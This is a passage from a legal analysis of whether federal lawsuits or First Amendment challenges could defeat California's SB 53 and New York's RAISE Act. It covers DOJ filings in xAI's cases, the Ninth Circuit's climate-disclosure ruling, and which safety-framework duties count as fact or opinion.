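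In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's law violated the Fourteenth Amendment because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, and because it exempted some discrimination intended to increase diversity. The department acknowledged the law's disclosure and reporting requirements but did not object to them.

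Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, agreed to pause enforcement on the day the department stepped in, and the court approved the pause three days later. Jung counts this as the task force's first win, which seems generous because no judge decided whether the law was constitutional. State legislators had also been discussing a replacement since at least March, before xAI sued, so it's hard to know how much the department's involvement contributed.

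Colorado repealed the law on May 14 and replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). xAI's suit continued after the repeal. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that, as of October, the state still wasn't enforcing the law and Weiser was preparing for an October 26 hearing on new rules. The April agreement lets xAI seek an injunction once those rules are final, so a court could still rule on its free-speech claim.

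Cooper, Weaver and colleagues at the law firm Jenner & Block suggested in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the federal intervention could signal a new effort to override state AI laws through litigation, and could encourage others to sue. The department's claim in that case would not work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, however, because neither law requires developers to prevent discrimination or treats anyone differently based on race or sex.

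The department's silence on disclosure probably doesn't mean it thinks states may compel it. A 1964 civil rights statute lets the Attorney General intervene in private suits over the denial of equal protection because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but no similar statute covers free speech. The department also had a political reason to concentrate on discrimination, since the order had accused Colorado of forcing "ideological bias" into AI models. Even so, the order had told Commerce to look for unconstitutional disclosure laws, Colorado's law contained disclosure duties, and xAI was already making a free speech argument. The department could at least have endorsed that argument in a brief. Its decision not to is mild evidence that compelled disclosure was a low priority in April.

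### Minnesota and *xAI v. Bonta*

The department's next filing in an xAI case concerned a lawsuit that was entirely about free speech. On July 27, 2026, xAI sued Minnesota over a ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of people from ordinary photographs. On August 18 the department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the federal government's views without making the government a party. According to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, the department took no side on whether the judge should block the law, although news coverage described the filing as backing xAI. The department argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry.

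The department could easily file a statement like that in a suit over SB 53. It would not need an injury to the federal government or a special statute, because a general law already lets it send lawyers to attend to federal interests in any pending case. It is less certain how much the statement would help the company. The judge refused to block Minnesota's law on September 4, and xAI appealed the same day. The timeline in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the refusal mainly to xAI's delay and its failure to show irreparable harm. xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed and had asked for an emergency order three days before the law took effect.

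That reasoning could be used against a developer planning to sue New York. Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, so a company that filed in late December would have waited nine months. The Minnesota decision doesn't bind judges in New York, and a company could argue that it needed to see how DIGIT would run the program. But a court could still find that the company waited too long, even if it sued before January 1.

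*xAI v. Bonta*, the challenge to California's training-data law, is a better place to look for the department's views on compelled disclosure. xAI's appeal is before the Ninth Circuit (No. 26-1591), where the federal government can file a friend-of-the-court brief without permission. A brief supporting xAI's free-speech claim would be much stronger evidence of a threat to SB 53 than anything the department did in Colorado or Minnesota. If the brief addressed only trade secrets, it would matter far less, because SB 53 lets developers redact those from what they publish.

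### Could the United States sue over companies' speech?

If the task force sued California on its own, alleging that SB 53 forces companies such as OpenAI and Meta to speak, it would first have to explain how SB 53 injures the United States. The First Amendment protects private speakers, and SB 53 doesn't restrict or compel anything the federal government says. A plaintiff can sometimes assert another person's rights, but usually only if the two have a close relationship and something prevents that person from suing. The second condition would probably be hard to meet, because large AI companies have the lawyers to sue for themselves.

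The department would also need legal authority to bring the case. Congress has never given the Attorney General a general power to sue states for violating private parties' constitutional rights. In *United States v. Mattson* (1979), the Ninth Circuit rejected a federal suit over conditions at a Montana institution for people with intellectual disabilities because no statute authorized it. The Third Circuit reached a similar result in 1980 in the department's suit against Philadelphia over police abuse. Congress later authorized federal suits over state institutions and police misconduct, but not over compelled speech.

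The department can cite one old precedent, *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court let the federal government obtain an injunction against railroad strikers without a specific statute because the strike obstructed the mail and interstate commerce. The Biden administration relied on that case in 2021 when it sued Texas over an abortion law. A trial judge agreed that the suit could proceed, an appeals court put the judge's order on hold, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the federal government could sue. The government had a reason to step in because Texas had designed its law to make ordinary challenges very difficult, whereas nothing in SB 53 or the RAISE Act stops a developer from suing in the usual way.

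A federal suit based only on companies' speech rights would therefore probably fail before a judge considered the First Amendment. Jung notes in his WLF commentary that the department relied on xAI as the plaintiff in Colorado and would have more difficulty suing alone.

The department may also have its own reasons to avoid the free-speech argument. Its lawyers defend federal disclosure rules, such as those for securities filings and drug labels. If they persuaded a court that a company's account of its own risks is fully protected speech, other companies would cite the ruling to challenge those rules. The order also calls for the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would have to satisfy the First Amendment too.

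### Other grounds for a federal suit

The federal government clearly has authority to sue when it claims that a state law conflicts with federal law, as it did over Arizona's immigration statute in a case the Supreme Court decided in 2012. That claim would be hard to make against SB 53 or the RAISE Act because no federal statute specifies what frontier developers must, or need not, publish about catastrophic risk.

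The administration's main candidate for preempting state AI laws is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on AI and described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The agency would use section 5 against companies that distort their models' answers to serve undisclosed goals, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026).

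That theory barely applies to the frontier laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to write about its model but let the company decide how the model answers. If a developer's safety framework called for refusing questions about dangerous pathogens, the developer would have to follow it, but the developer chose that rule and can change it. In comments to the FTC, the digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that the agency can't preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. It also argued that the proposal would itself violate the First Amendment and that the proposal's disclaimers would make the problem worse. The preemption objection looks sound, because a policy statement explains how an agency reads the law and doesn't have the force of law.

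In September 2026 an ethics watchdog sued for records about what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Even if such a regime exists, unwritten arrangements between companies and federal officials can't override a state statute.

The department could also make a more inventive argument based on foreign policy, that SB 53 interferes with the president's efforts to win what the order calls a race with adversaries. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe around the Nazi era. The Court found that the law interfered with the president's agreements with foreign governments on compensating Holocaust victims. A domestic order about regulatory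 burdens is much weaker support than those agreements, especially after *Medellín*.

The remaining ground is interstate commerce, which both the order and the Attorney General's memo list first. When the department sued New York in May 2025 over a law charging fossil fuel companies for climate damage, it combined commerce claims with arguments about federal environmental law and foreign affairs. A similar complaint against the RAISE Act is plausible, since the Evans letter already contains much of the argument. But the claim would still be unlikely to succeed, because having the United States as plaintiff wouldn't make the laws more burdensome or less useful. It would also target the statute's reach as a whole, so the suit might never produce a ruling on which duties unlawfully compel speech.

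### What Congress might do

Congress could override both laws even if they are constitutional. In a framework released in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." The December order had barred the president's advisers from proposing to override state laws on child safety, on AI data centers and computing infrastructure, or on a state's own purchases of AI. Frontier safety isn't on that list, although the order allowed the advisers to add topics.

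In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more detailed proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, while requiring large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. So the sponsors objected to separate state rules but accepted the basic idea behind SB 53. If California violates the First Amendment by forcing a company to describe catastrophic risks, a federal statute imposing the same duty would be just as vulnerable.

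The draft might not override every duty in the two state laws. Its exemption for state laws "of general applicability" probably wouldn't help, because the phrase usually refers to laws that don't single out AI, and SB 53 would likely fall outside it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*. A second exemption, for state laws on "post-deployment activities," looks more promising for the states. The draft's definition, quoted in Jung's WLF commentary, includes deploying, distributing, offering or using an AI system. California could argue that a transparency report concerns offering a model to the public, since release triggers the duty. A safety framework would be harder to fit within the exemption, because it covers decisions that a developer makes both before and after release.

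The draft faced opposition from the start, and the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." Anthropic argued that courts should read any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favor of the states. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against an earlier attempt to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. A separate Senate bill from Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would have a federal center help agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung thinks this bill could let agencies take over the whole field and displace state laws by implication, but a court would have little reason to find that a voluntary practice conflicts with a mandatory state requirement.

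If Congress passed something like the House draft, developers would have much less reason to sue over the state laws during the three-year ban. Any company that still objected to describing catastrophic risks would have to challenge the federal duty, which the Justice Department would normally defend.

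## Which free-speech test a court would apply

The outcome of a free-speech challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act would depend mostly on whether the required documents count as commercial speech. If they do, the state would have a fair chance under intermediate scrutiny or *Zauderer*. If they don't, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny, and the state would probably lose. The best guides are rulings on other disclosure laws, most of them from California.

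### The climate-disclosure ruling

The most important of these cases is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on November 9, 2026. Business groups had challenged two California laws that Newsom signed in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

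The trial judge refused to block either climate disclosure law because he thought both regulated commercial speech. The appeals court agreed about only part of SB 253. In *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, Stempel (2026) described the ruling as a partial victory for the business groups.

| What companies must disclose | Commercial speech? | Test | Likely winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
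| Emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy (SB 253, "Scope 1" and "Scope 2") | Yes | Intermediate scrutiny | California |
| Emissions by others in their supply chains and by their customers (SB 253, "Scope 3") | No | Strict scrutiny | The business groups |
| Financial risks from climate change (SB 261) | No | Strict scrutiny | The business groups |

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, treated a company's own emissions as facts about its operations that matter to investors. She compared the figures to product warnings, because high emissions may signal lower returns. She added that no company has to accept blame for its emissions or endorse the state's climate policies, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). So in the Ninth Circuit, a mandatory report can be commercial speech even if it isn't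 an advertisement, and the relevant transaction can be an investment. That helps California defend SB 53, because people deciding whether to invest in an AI company, or to build a business on its model, could reasonably want to know how the company protects that model from theft.

California still had to justify the emissions reports, and it offered three reasons. The court accepted that investors need accurate data. It also accepted the goal of cutting emissions, crediting studies that found reductions of about 7% to 8% where companies had to report. But it rejected the claim that the law prevented misleading speech. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the state hadn't shown that companies routinely mislead people when they talk about climate change.

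California would need similar evidence for SB 53, and some of it would be hard to get. The legislature found that AI companies' voluntary reporting was inconsistent, which supports a need for better information but doesn't show deception. It would be even harder to show that disclosure makes catastrophes less likely, because researchers can't count AI catastrophes that didn't happen the way they can measure a company's emissions before and after a reporting law. The state might have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether companies test their models more thoroughly when they must publish summaries of the results.

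The requirement to report supply-chain emissions failed because those emissions come from other people's conduct. The court thought they had too little to do with the reporting company's own operations and finances for the reports to count as commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny. The state then had trouble showing that the reports would even be accurate, since a company would have to collect figures from its suppliers and contractors or estimate them from industry averages. The court also said California could encourage voluntary reporting or produce its own estimates instead. The business groups had proposed state estimates for companies' own emissions too, but the court applied intermediate scrutiny to those reports and rejected the alternative, so the choice of test mattered a lot.

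SB 261 failed for a different reason. Although a company's climate risks concern its own business, describing them means predicting future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. The court also thought the law made companies judge how climate change should affect their plans, within a framework the state had chosen. It saw that judgment as a subjective opinion on a politically contested subject. It suggested that California could instead offer incentives for voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly.

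SB 261 is the closest match to SB 53's requirement to publish risk-assessment summaries, and the similarity hurts California's defense of SB 53. Both laws make large companies describe harms that haven't happened. A developer would argue that experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and that its own assessment of the danger is as much a prediction as an oil company's view of future climate laws.

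California could fairly reply that researchers can test whether a model gives useful instructions for growing a pathogen, but not what Congress will do about carbon in 2035. SB 53 requires a summary of assessments the company has already carried out, and it ties each public summary to the release of a particular model. It also doesn't require the company to say how AI risk should change its business strategy. These differences would help California more in defending the disclosure of test results than the disclosure of conclusions about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

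The court suggested that California regulate emissions directly. Under strict scrutiny, a state may likewise have to explain why it didn't regulate AI companies' conduct instead of requiring them to write about safety. That would be awkward for both states. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York's legislators dropped the RAISE bill's ban on unsafe deployment, partly because they wanted something less burdensome, and a duty to write about safety usually costs a company less than a binding safety standard.

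*Sanchez* is a preliminary ruling, so California can still try to win with more evidence. The trial court must also decide whether the supply-chain rule is severable. Meanwhile, the appeals court's legal reasoning binds federal trial judges in California. Judge Mark Bennett agreed with only part of the result and dissented from the rest, and WilmerHale expected this split to lead to further review. It estimated that the deadline for asking a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the case was around November 23. The Dispute Index listed no petition when it updated its page on November 23, though courts can extend such deadlines.

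### The training-data case

*xAI v. Bonta* is closer to SB 53 in subject. It concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires generative AI developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and why the developer cleaned or modified it.

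xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and posted a limited summary the next day. California argued that the company had no standing. Judge Jesus Bernal disagreed, because xAI plainly didn't want to disclose more and the state wouldn't rule out enforcing the law against it, according to PPC Land (2026). A developer could follow the same path under SB 53 by publishing a minimal safety framework and suing over the rest.

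On March 4, 2026, Judge Bernal refused to block AB 2013, California's training-data disclosure law. He started from *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit case about reports that drug companies file with Oregon. As he read it, a law that makes a company speak directly to the public normally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He found that training-data summaries probably are commercial because they help people decide which model to use and whether to rely on its answers. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), reprints much of his reasoning.

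xAI had argued that California wanted to expose biased data and thereby influence what AI models say. Bernal replied that the language about bias came from a labor federation that supported the bill. Nothing in the statute suggested a plan to censor models based on their data.

His account of commercial speech fits SB 53's basic transparency report well, because a model's intended uses, supported languages and restrictions are clearly useful to a customer choosing one. The account fits the safety framework less well, because legislators wrote that duty mainly to protect the public. The victims of an attack planned with an AI model may never have used the model or thought about buying it. California would do better to stress that business customers and investors care about safety too.

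Bernal then had to choose between the two tests for commercial speech, *Zauderer* and intermediate scrutiny. He said he might be inclined to find that the summaries met *Zauderer*'s conditions, but applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertisements.

That choice is hard to reconcile with Ninth Circuit precedent. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), which concerned safety notices for cell phone buyers, the court held that *Zauderer* can apply even when the government isn't trying to prevent deception. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST, 2026) made this point in a brief supporting California on appeal. *Sanchez* didn't settle the matter, because the emissions reports passed intermediate scrutiny and the court didn't need to consider the easier test.

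Under intermediate scrutiny, Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he said later evidence might show that the summaries help consumers very little, or that California demanded more than it needed. He concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits," though not a likelihood. A state can defeat a request to block its law before trial and still lose at trial if it can't show what its disclosures accomplish.

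xAI's other claims also failed at this stage. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals." xAI hadn't explained what made its own datasets distinctive enough to be trade secrets. On vagueness, he thought that the phrase "high-level summary" was probably clear enough because the statute follows it with a list of topics. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also list what a framework must cover, so the same reasoning should help them.

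The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, nine days after it decided *Sanchez*. It had not published a decision as of November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny and says even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what data to collect. California calls the summaries factual product disclosures that help people compare systems and see where their biases or limits might come from. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends.

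A case about SB 53 would also raise the difficult question of which facts a state can require a company to disclose. If the state could require any fact that interests a customer, it could demand almost anything. California needs a limit that still allows it to require disclosure of safety practices, and it could use the distinction in *Sanchez* between facts about a company's own operations and wider opinions.

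The appeal could hurt SB 53 more than it could help. If the court holds that training-data summaries aren't commercial speech, SB 53's required product facts would be easier to challenge, and its risk summaries easier still. If California wins, the ruling might protect only factual descriptions of a product, such as the sources of a dataset. It might not cover an estimate of the chance that a model will help someone kill fifty people, because that chance isn't a matter of record. A ruling that rested only on xAI's failure to provide evidence would give other developers even less guidance.

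### Existing policies and compelled opinions

Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 had already relied on the distinction between facts and opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) considered a law that made large social media companies report to California's attorney general whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. He wrote that a company's existing terms of service and moderation policies may be commercial speech, but that its opinions about those policies, and its reasons for them, are different. He rejected the state's argument that the law only required transparency and didn't force any company to adopt a policy on these subjects, because a platform that has to say whether it counts a certain kind of post as hate speech has to reveal its position on a political argument. He also objected that companies had to "recast"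 their practices in the state's language. The court applied strict scrutiny and ordered the trial judge to block the disputed reporting requirements, but it didn't decide whether California could require companies to report their terms of service and general enforcement methods.

Less than three weeks earlier, the same three judges, including Bennett, had decided *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024). A California law required online businesses to assess how their services might expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce the risk. The court held that this forced businesses to give opinions about potential harm and probably failed strict scrutiny in all its applications. It made no difference that businesses would give the assessments to the attorney general on request and that the state would keep them confidential. EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the law, emphasizes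 in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC* (2024) that the court objected to making companies evaluate how their handling of data might direct children toward harmful content. The court lifted the order blocking other parts of the law, such as limits on collecting and selling children's data, as the National Law Review notes.

Like a moderation policy, a safety framework describes rules a company applies to its product, and most large developers had written one before any law required it. Like the assessments for children, it identifies possible harms and what the company will do about them. A developer that already publishes its framework would have trouble claiming that the whole document is an opinion it doesn't want to give. It would have a stronger objection to being required to explain how it "approaches" a topic it would rather leave out, or to sort its concerns using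 the state's definition of catastrophic risk.

California could argue that both 2024 cases were about control over other people's speech. A platform that defines disinformation is deciding what its users may say, and a business that assesses harmful content is judging what children may see. Securing a model's weights against theft involves no such judgment. But the argument doesn't cover everything in a framework, because some safety measures determine which questions a model will refuse to answer. Those refusals look more like content moderation, even if few people would defend a right to detailed help making a nerve agent. *Sanchez* also weakens the argument, because SB 261 received strict scrutiny even though it didn't involve moderating anyone's speech.

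*X Corp.* also helps challengers because the court found that, despite *Moody*, it could consider a challenge to the reporting duty in all its applications. The court reasoned that every company's report on the listed categories raised the same problem. A developer could therefore try to challenge only the public risk summaries, not the product facts.

### What commentators expect

The most direct assessment comes from Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), whose *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* discusses SB 53 and the RAISE Act alongside AB 2013. They think such laws could survive, but that states can no longer assume every factual disclosure requirement will get lenient review, because courts disagree about what counts as commercial speech and when *Zauderer* applies. Their first recommendation to legislators is to ask companies for facts rather than judgments.

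They wrote in June 2026, before *Sanchez*, and the ruling fits their analysis well. They suggested that judges may be more comfortable with disclosures that tell users how a product works than with ones that imply it is harmful. That could be a problem for both AI laws, which legislators wrote because they thought frontier models might be dangerous. But the emissions reports survived even though high figures can make a company look bad, so courts won't necessarily strike down a requirement to disclose unflattering facts.

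Sokhansanj and Arnold also warn that a dispute doesn't have to be political to count as controversial. The Supreme Court gave new force to the requirement that compelled disclosures be uncontroversial when it ruled in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) for crisis pregnancy centers that objected to notices mentioning abortion. Since then, the Ninth Circuit has refused to apply *Zauderer* to cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the danger, as they also do about catastrophic AI risk.

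LASST's brief suggests a good response, which is that under AB 2013 the developer writes its own summary and can add whatever context it likes. In the cancer cases, by contrast, the state wanted businesses to display a warning they thought was false or misleading. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give developers the same freedom as AB 2013, so a company that considers the risk of catastrophe tiny can say so and explain why. This makes companies less likely to be forced to repeat the state's message, but it doesn't answer the complaint in *X Corp.* that a company may not want to take a public position at all.

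LASST, which filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups, wants the Ninth Circuit to treat training-data summaries like ingredient labels and apply *Zauderer*. It also points out that companies rarely want to publish unfavorable facts. If reluctance were enough to make speech noncommercial, drug companies could object to listing side effects. That argument is convincing for facts about a product, but less convincing for a company's forecast of what people might do with the product.

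The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting the same law. The brief argues for relaxed review when a law helps people get accurate information about commercial products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The First Amendment protects the interests of readers and listeners as well as those of speakers. The harder issue for SB 53 is whether a prediction can be "accurate information" before anyone knows how it turns out.

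Supporters of AI disclosure laws expect California to defeat xAI's lawsuit but worry about the effects of a loss. A broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that joined LASST's brief, told the publication that xAI's chance was "probably pretty low." He made that estimate in July, before *Sanchez* showed that the Ninth Circuit was willing to block risk reports while upholding factual ones. A ruling against only the laws' risk-related duties now looks more likely than one that strikes down every AI disclosure law.

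Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, wrote that *NetChoice v. Bonta* cast doubt on laws requiring businesses to assess impacts or risks, including laws about AI. Goldman, a law professor who had criticized the children's code, regards such assessments as a tool of censorship. That description fits reports on harmful online content better than reports on stolen model weights. But Goldman's prediction has held up fairly well, since the court in *Sanchez* viewed reports on climate risk with the same suspicion.

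### How the law differs in New York

The Second Circuit hears appeals from federal courts in New York, so the Ninth Circuit's decisions in *Sanchez* and the two 2024 cases wouldn't bind a judge considering the RAISE Act. The judge could still find their reasoning persuasive, and would have to follow Supreme Court cases such as *NIFLA*.

Second Circuit law is more favorable to factual disclosure requirements, mainly because its use of *Zauderer* is more settled. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), the court upheld a Vermont law requiring labels on certain light bulbs to state that they contained mercury and explain how to dispose of them. The court applied the lenient test even though the law was meant to keep mercury out of the environment rather than to prevent deception of customers. It used the same approach in 2009 to uphold New York City's rule that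 chain restaurants post calorie counts. A judge in the Second Circuit would have less reason than Bernal to begin with intermediate scrutiny.

The Second Circuit also limits the disclosures a state can require. In 1996 it sided with dairy companies challenging a Vermont law on labeling milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, because consumer curiosity alone didn't justify the requirement. Preventing mass deaths would give New York a stronger reason for the RAISE Act. In *Safelite v. Jepsen* (2014), the court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Connecticut law that made a company recommending its own auto glass shop also name a competitor. It declined to use the lenient test because the required speech wasn't about the company's own product. The Ninth Circuit's concern about supply-chain emissions was similar but led to a more demanding test.

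LASST also cites *Volokh v. James*, a 2025 Second Circuit case about a New York law on how social media companies respond to complaints of hateful conduct. According to the brief, the court reasoned that a law can require a business to state factual, uncontroversial terms of its service without drawing it into a controversy. If a later court reads the case that way, New York could argue that a safety framework describes terms and practices, even if its subject is controversial.

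These differences help the RAISE Act's basic transparency report most, because it consists of facts about a product. They also help the factual details in the risk summaries, such as whether outside evaluators took part, and the safety framework to the extent that it describes procedures a company actually uses. New York's wording may help the framework a little, because how a company "handles" a risk sounds more like existing practice than how it "approaches" one. The registration statement probably doesn't depend on these differences, since states routinely collect business names and ownership details.

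The advantage is smaller when a duty requires judgment. Even in New York, a judge who considers a forecast of catastrophic risk an opinion would apply a stricter test than *Zauderer*. If the two circuits reached different results, a developer might win an order against SB 53 and still have to publish nearly the same document for New York.

### Five questions to ask about each duty

The cases suggest five questions for comparing the duties in the two AI laws, though no court has adopted them as a test.

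| Question | Easier for the state to defend | Harder to defend | Main cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it a fact or a judgment? | Measured emissions; sources of training data | Predictions of climate risk; opinions about harm to children | *Sanchez*, *xAI*, *NetChoice* |
| Does it concern the company's own conduct or others'? | Emissions from a company's own operations | Emissions by suppliers and customers | *Sanchez*, *Safelite* |
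| Is it tied to a product or transaction? | Information that helps people choose an AI model or an investment | A company's views on public controversies | *xAI*, *Sanchez*, *X Corp.* |
| Does the company use its own terms or the state's? | Existing terms of service | Practices rewritten to fit the state's categories | *X Corp.*, *Sanchez* |
| Does the company publish it or file it confidentially? | Reports to a regulator | Statements made directly to the public | *Stolfi*, *xAI* |

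Of these questions, whether a duty calls for fact or judgment matters most, because judgment was central to the state's loss in *X Corp.*, *NetChoice* and the SB 261 part of *Sanchez*. Confidentiality matters less, since it didn't save the assessments in *NetChoice*. The use of state categories isn't enough by itself to defeat a duty. AB 2013 lists twelve topics and makes developers address the public directly, but Bernal let California enforce it because the answers are mostly facts about a product. However, a state can lose on just one of the more important questions. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to the disclosure of supply-chain emissions, even though these are numbers rather than opinions, because they described what other people had done.

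## The duty to publish and follow a safety framework

The safety framework is the central document in both laws. States have wide power to make companies follow safety procedures but much less power to make them tell the public what they think could go wrong, so a court would have to consider the duty to follow the framework separately from the duty to publish it.

### Publishing and complying

California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 requires a company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. New York uses the same verbs, and both states also have rules about keeping the document current.

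| What the company must do | Speech or conduct? |
| --- | --- |
| Write a framework | Mostly conduct, as long as the document stays in the company's files |
| Cover ten listed topics | Speech |
| Post the framework on its website | Speech |
| Review it at least once a year | Conduct |
| Publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | Speech |
| Implement the framework and comply with it | Conduct |

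Governments often require written procedures, such as airline operating manuals and chemical plant safety plans, and few people think of these as compelled speech. In its 2024 *NetChoice* decision, the Ninth Circuit treated even confidential assessments as compelled opinions, which makes this slightly less certain for AI companies. But those assessments were about whether children might see harmful content, and a procedure for guarding a server room is much closer to an airline manual.

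The duty to follow the framework is the easiest part to defend. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a source sue newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then printed his name. The First Amendment didn't exempt the newspapers from the general law on enforcing promises, partly because they had chosen what to promise. A developer likewise chooses what goes into its framework.

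A developer could answer that the newspapers chose to make their promises, whereas SB 53 requires it to write commitments and then fines it for breaking them. That difference is real, but it mainly supports an objection to the duty to write and publish. Once a company has committed to testing whether each of its models can help someone make bioweapons, requiring it to run the test regulates what it does in its laboratory.

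The duty to justify changes is much more open to constitutional challenge, though it takes up only a few words in each statute. The Ninth Circuit suggested in *X Corp.* that a company's policies might be commercial speech but not its reasons for them, and a justification has to state those reasons. If a developer relaxed its rule on cyberattack risk because a competitor had released an equally capable model without the same safeguards, it would have to explain that to the public, even if it would rather change the rule quietly. California could point out that its statute sets no minimum length and doesn't say which reasons are good enough. That makes the burden small, but the developer would still have to give its reasons.

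### What the ten topics ask for

Both states require a safety framework to cover the same ten topics. For most of them, a company must describe its existing practices, but for a few it must give its judgment about danger.

| Topic | Practice or judgment? |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Using national, international and industry standards | Practice |
| 2. Setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Judgment |
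| 3. Applying mitigations based on the results of assessments | Both |
| 4. Reviewing assessments and the adequacy of mitigations before release or extensive internal use | Both |
| 5. Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Practice |
| 6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a model is substantially modified | Practice |
| 7. Securing unreleased model weights | Practice |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Mostly practice |
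| 9. Internal governance | Practice |
| 10. Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight | Judgment |

A company can answer the six practice topics by describing what it does, such as which committee approves a release, who can access the weights, and whether it hires outside testers. Some answers might be embarrassing, but *Sanchez* upheld a requirement to report emissions, which can also embarrass a company.

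The thresholds are harder to defend. To set one, a company has to decide how capable a model must be before it could contribute to killing more than 50 people. One developer might set the threshold at a model that helps a biology student make a known pathogen, and another at a model that helps an expert design a new one. Both choices depend on guesses about who would misuse the model and what other obstacles they would face.

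Even so, the wording of the judgment topics helps the states. Both statutes require a company to describe how it reviews whether its mitigations are adequate, not to declare that they are. SB 261, the blocked climate law, required companies to report their risks, whereas a framework can mostly describe a method. A company's conclusions about a particular model belong in its release-time summaries, which a separate duty covers.

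The New York State Senate text also defines a framework in terms of method, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. But the law requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, and that detail could turn a description of method into an account of opinions. For example, a company that says a safety board reviews its test results is stating a fact, but a page on how the board decides whether a risk is tolerable would probably be opinion.

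California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. The duty would be easier to defend if the attorney general accepted short, factual answers, and easier to challenge if companies had to explain their risk tolerance more fully.

### The case against the duty

A challenger would start with SB 261. That law made companies write about governance, strategy and risk management under headings the state had chosen. The framework has the same general structure, and a developer can't replace the state's subject with its own. Imagine a developer that thinks the main dangers of AI are mass unemployment and government surveillance, and that regards escaping models as science fiction. It must still publish a document organized around weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Expressing its doubts there would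 still mean taking a public position, which was the problem in *X Corp.*

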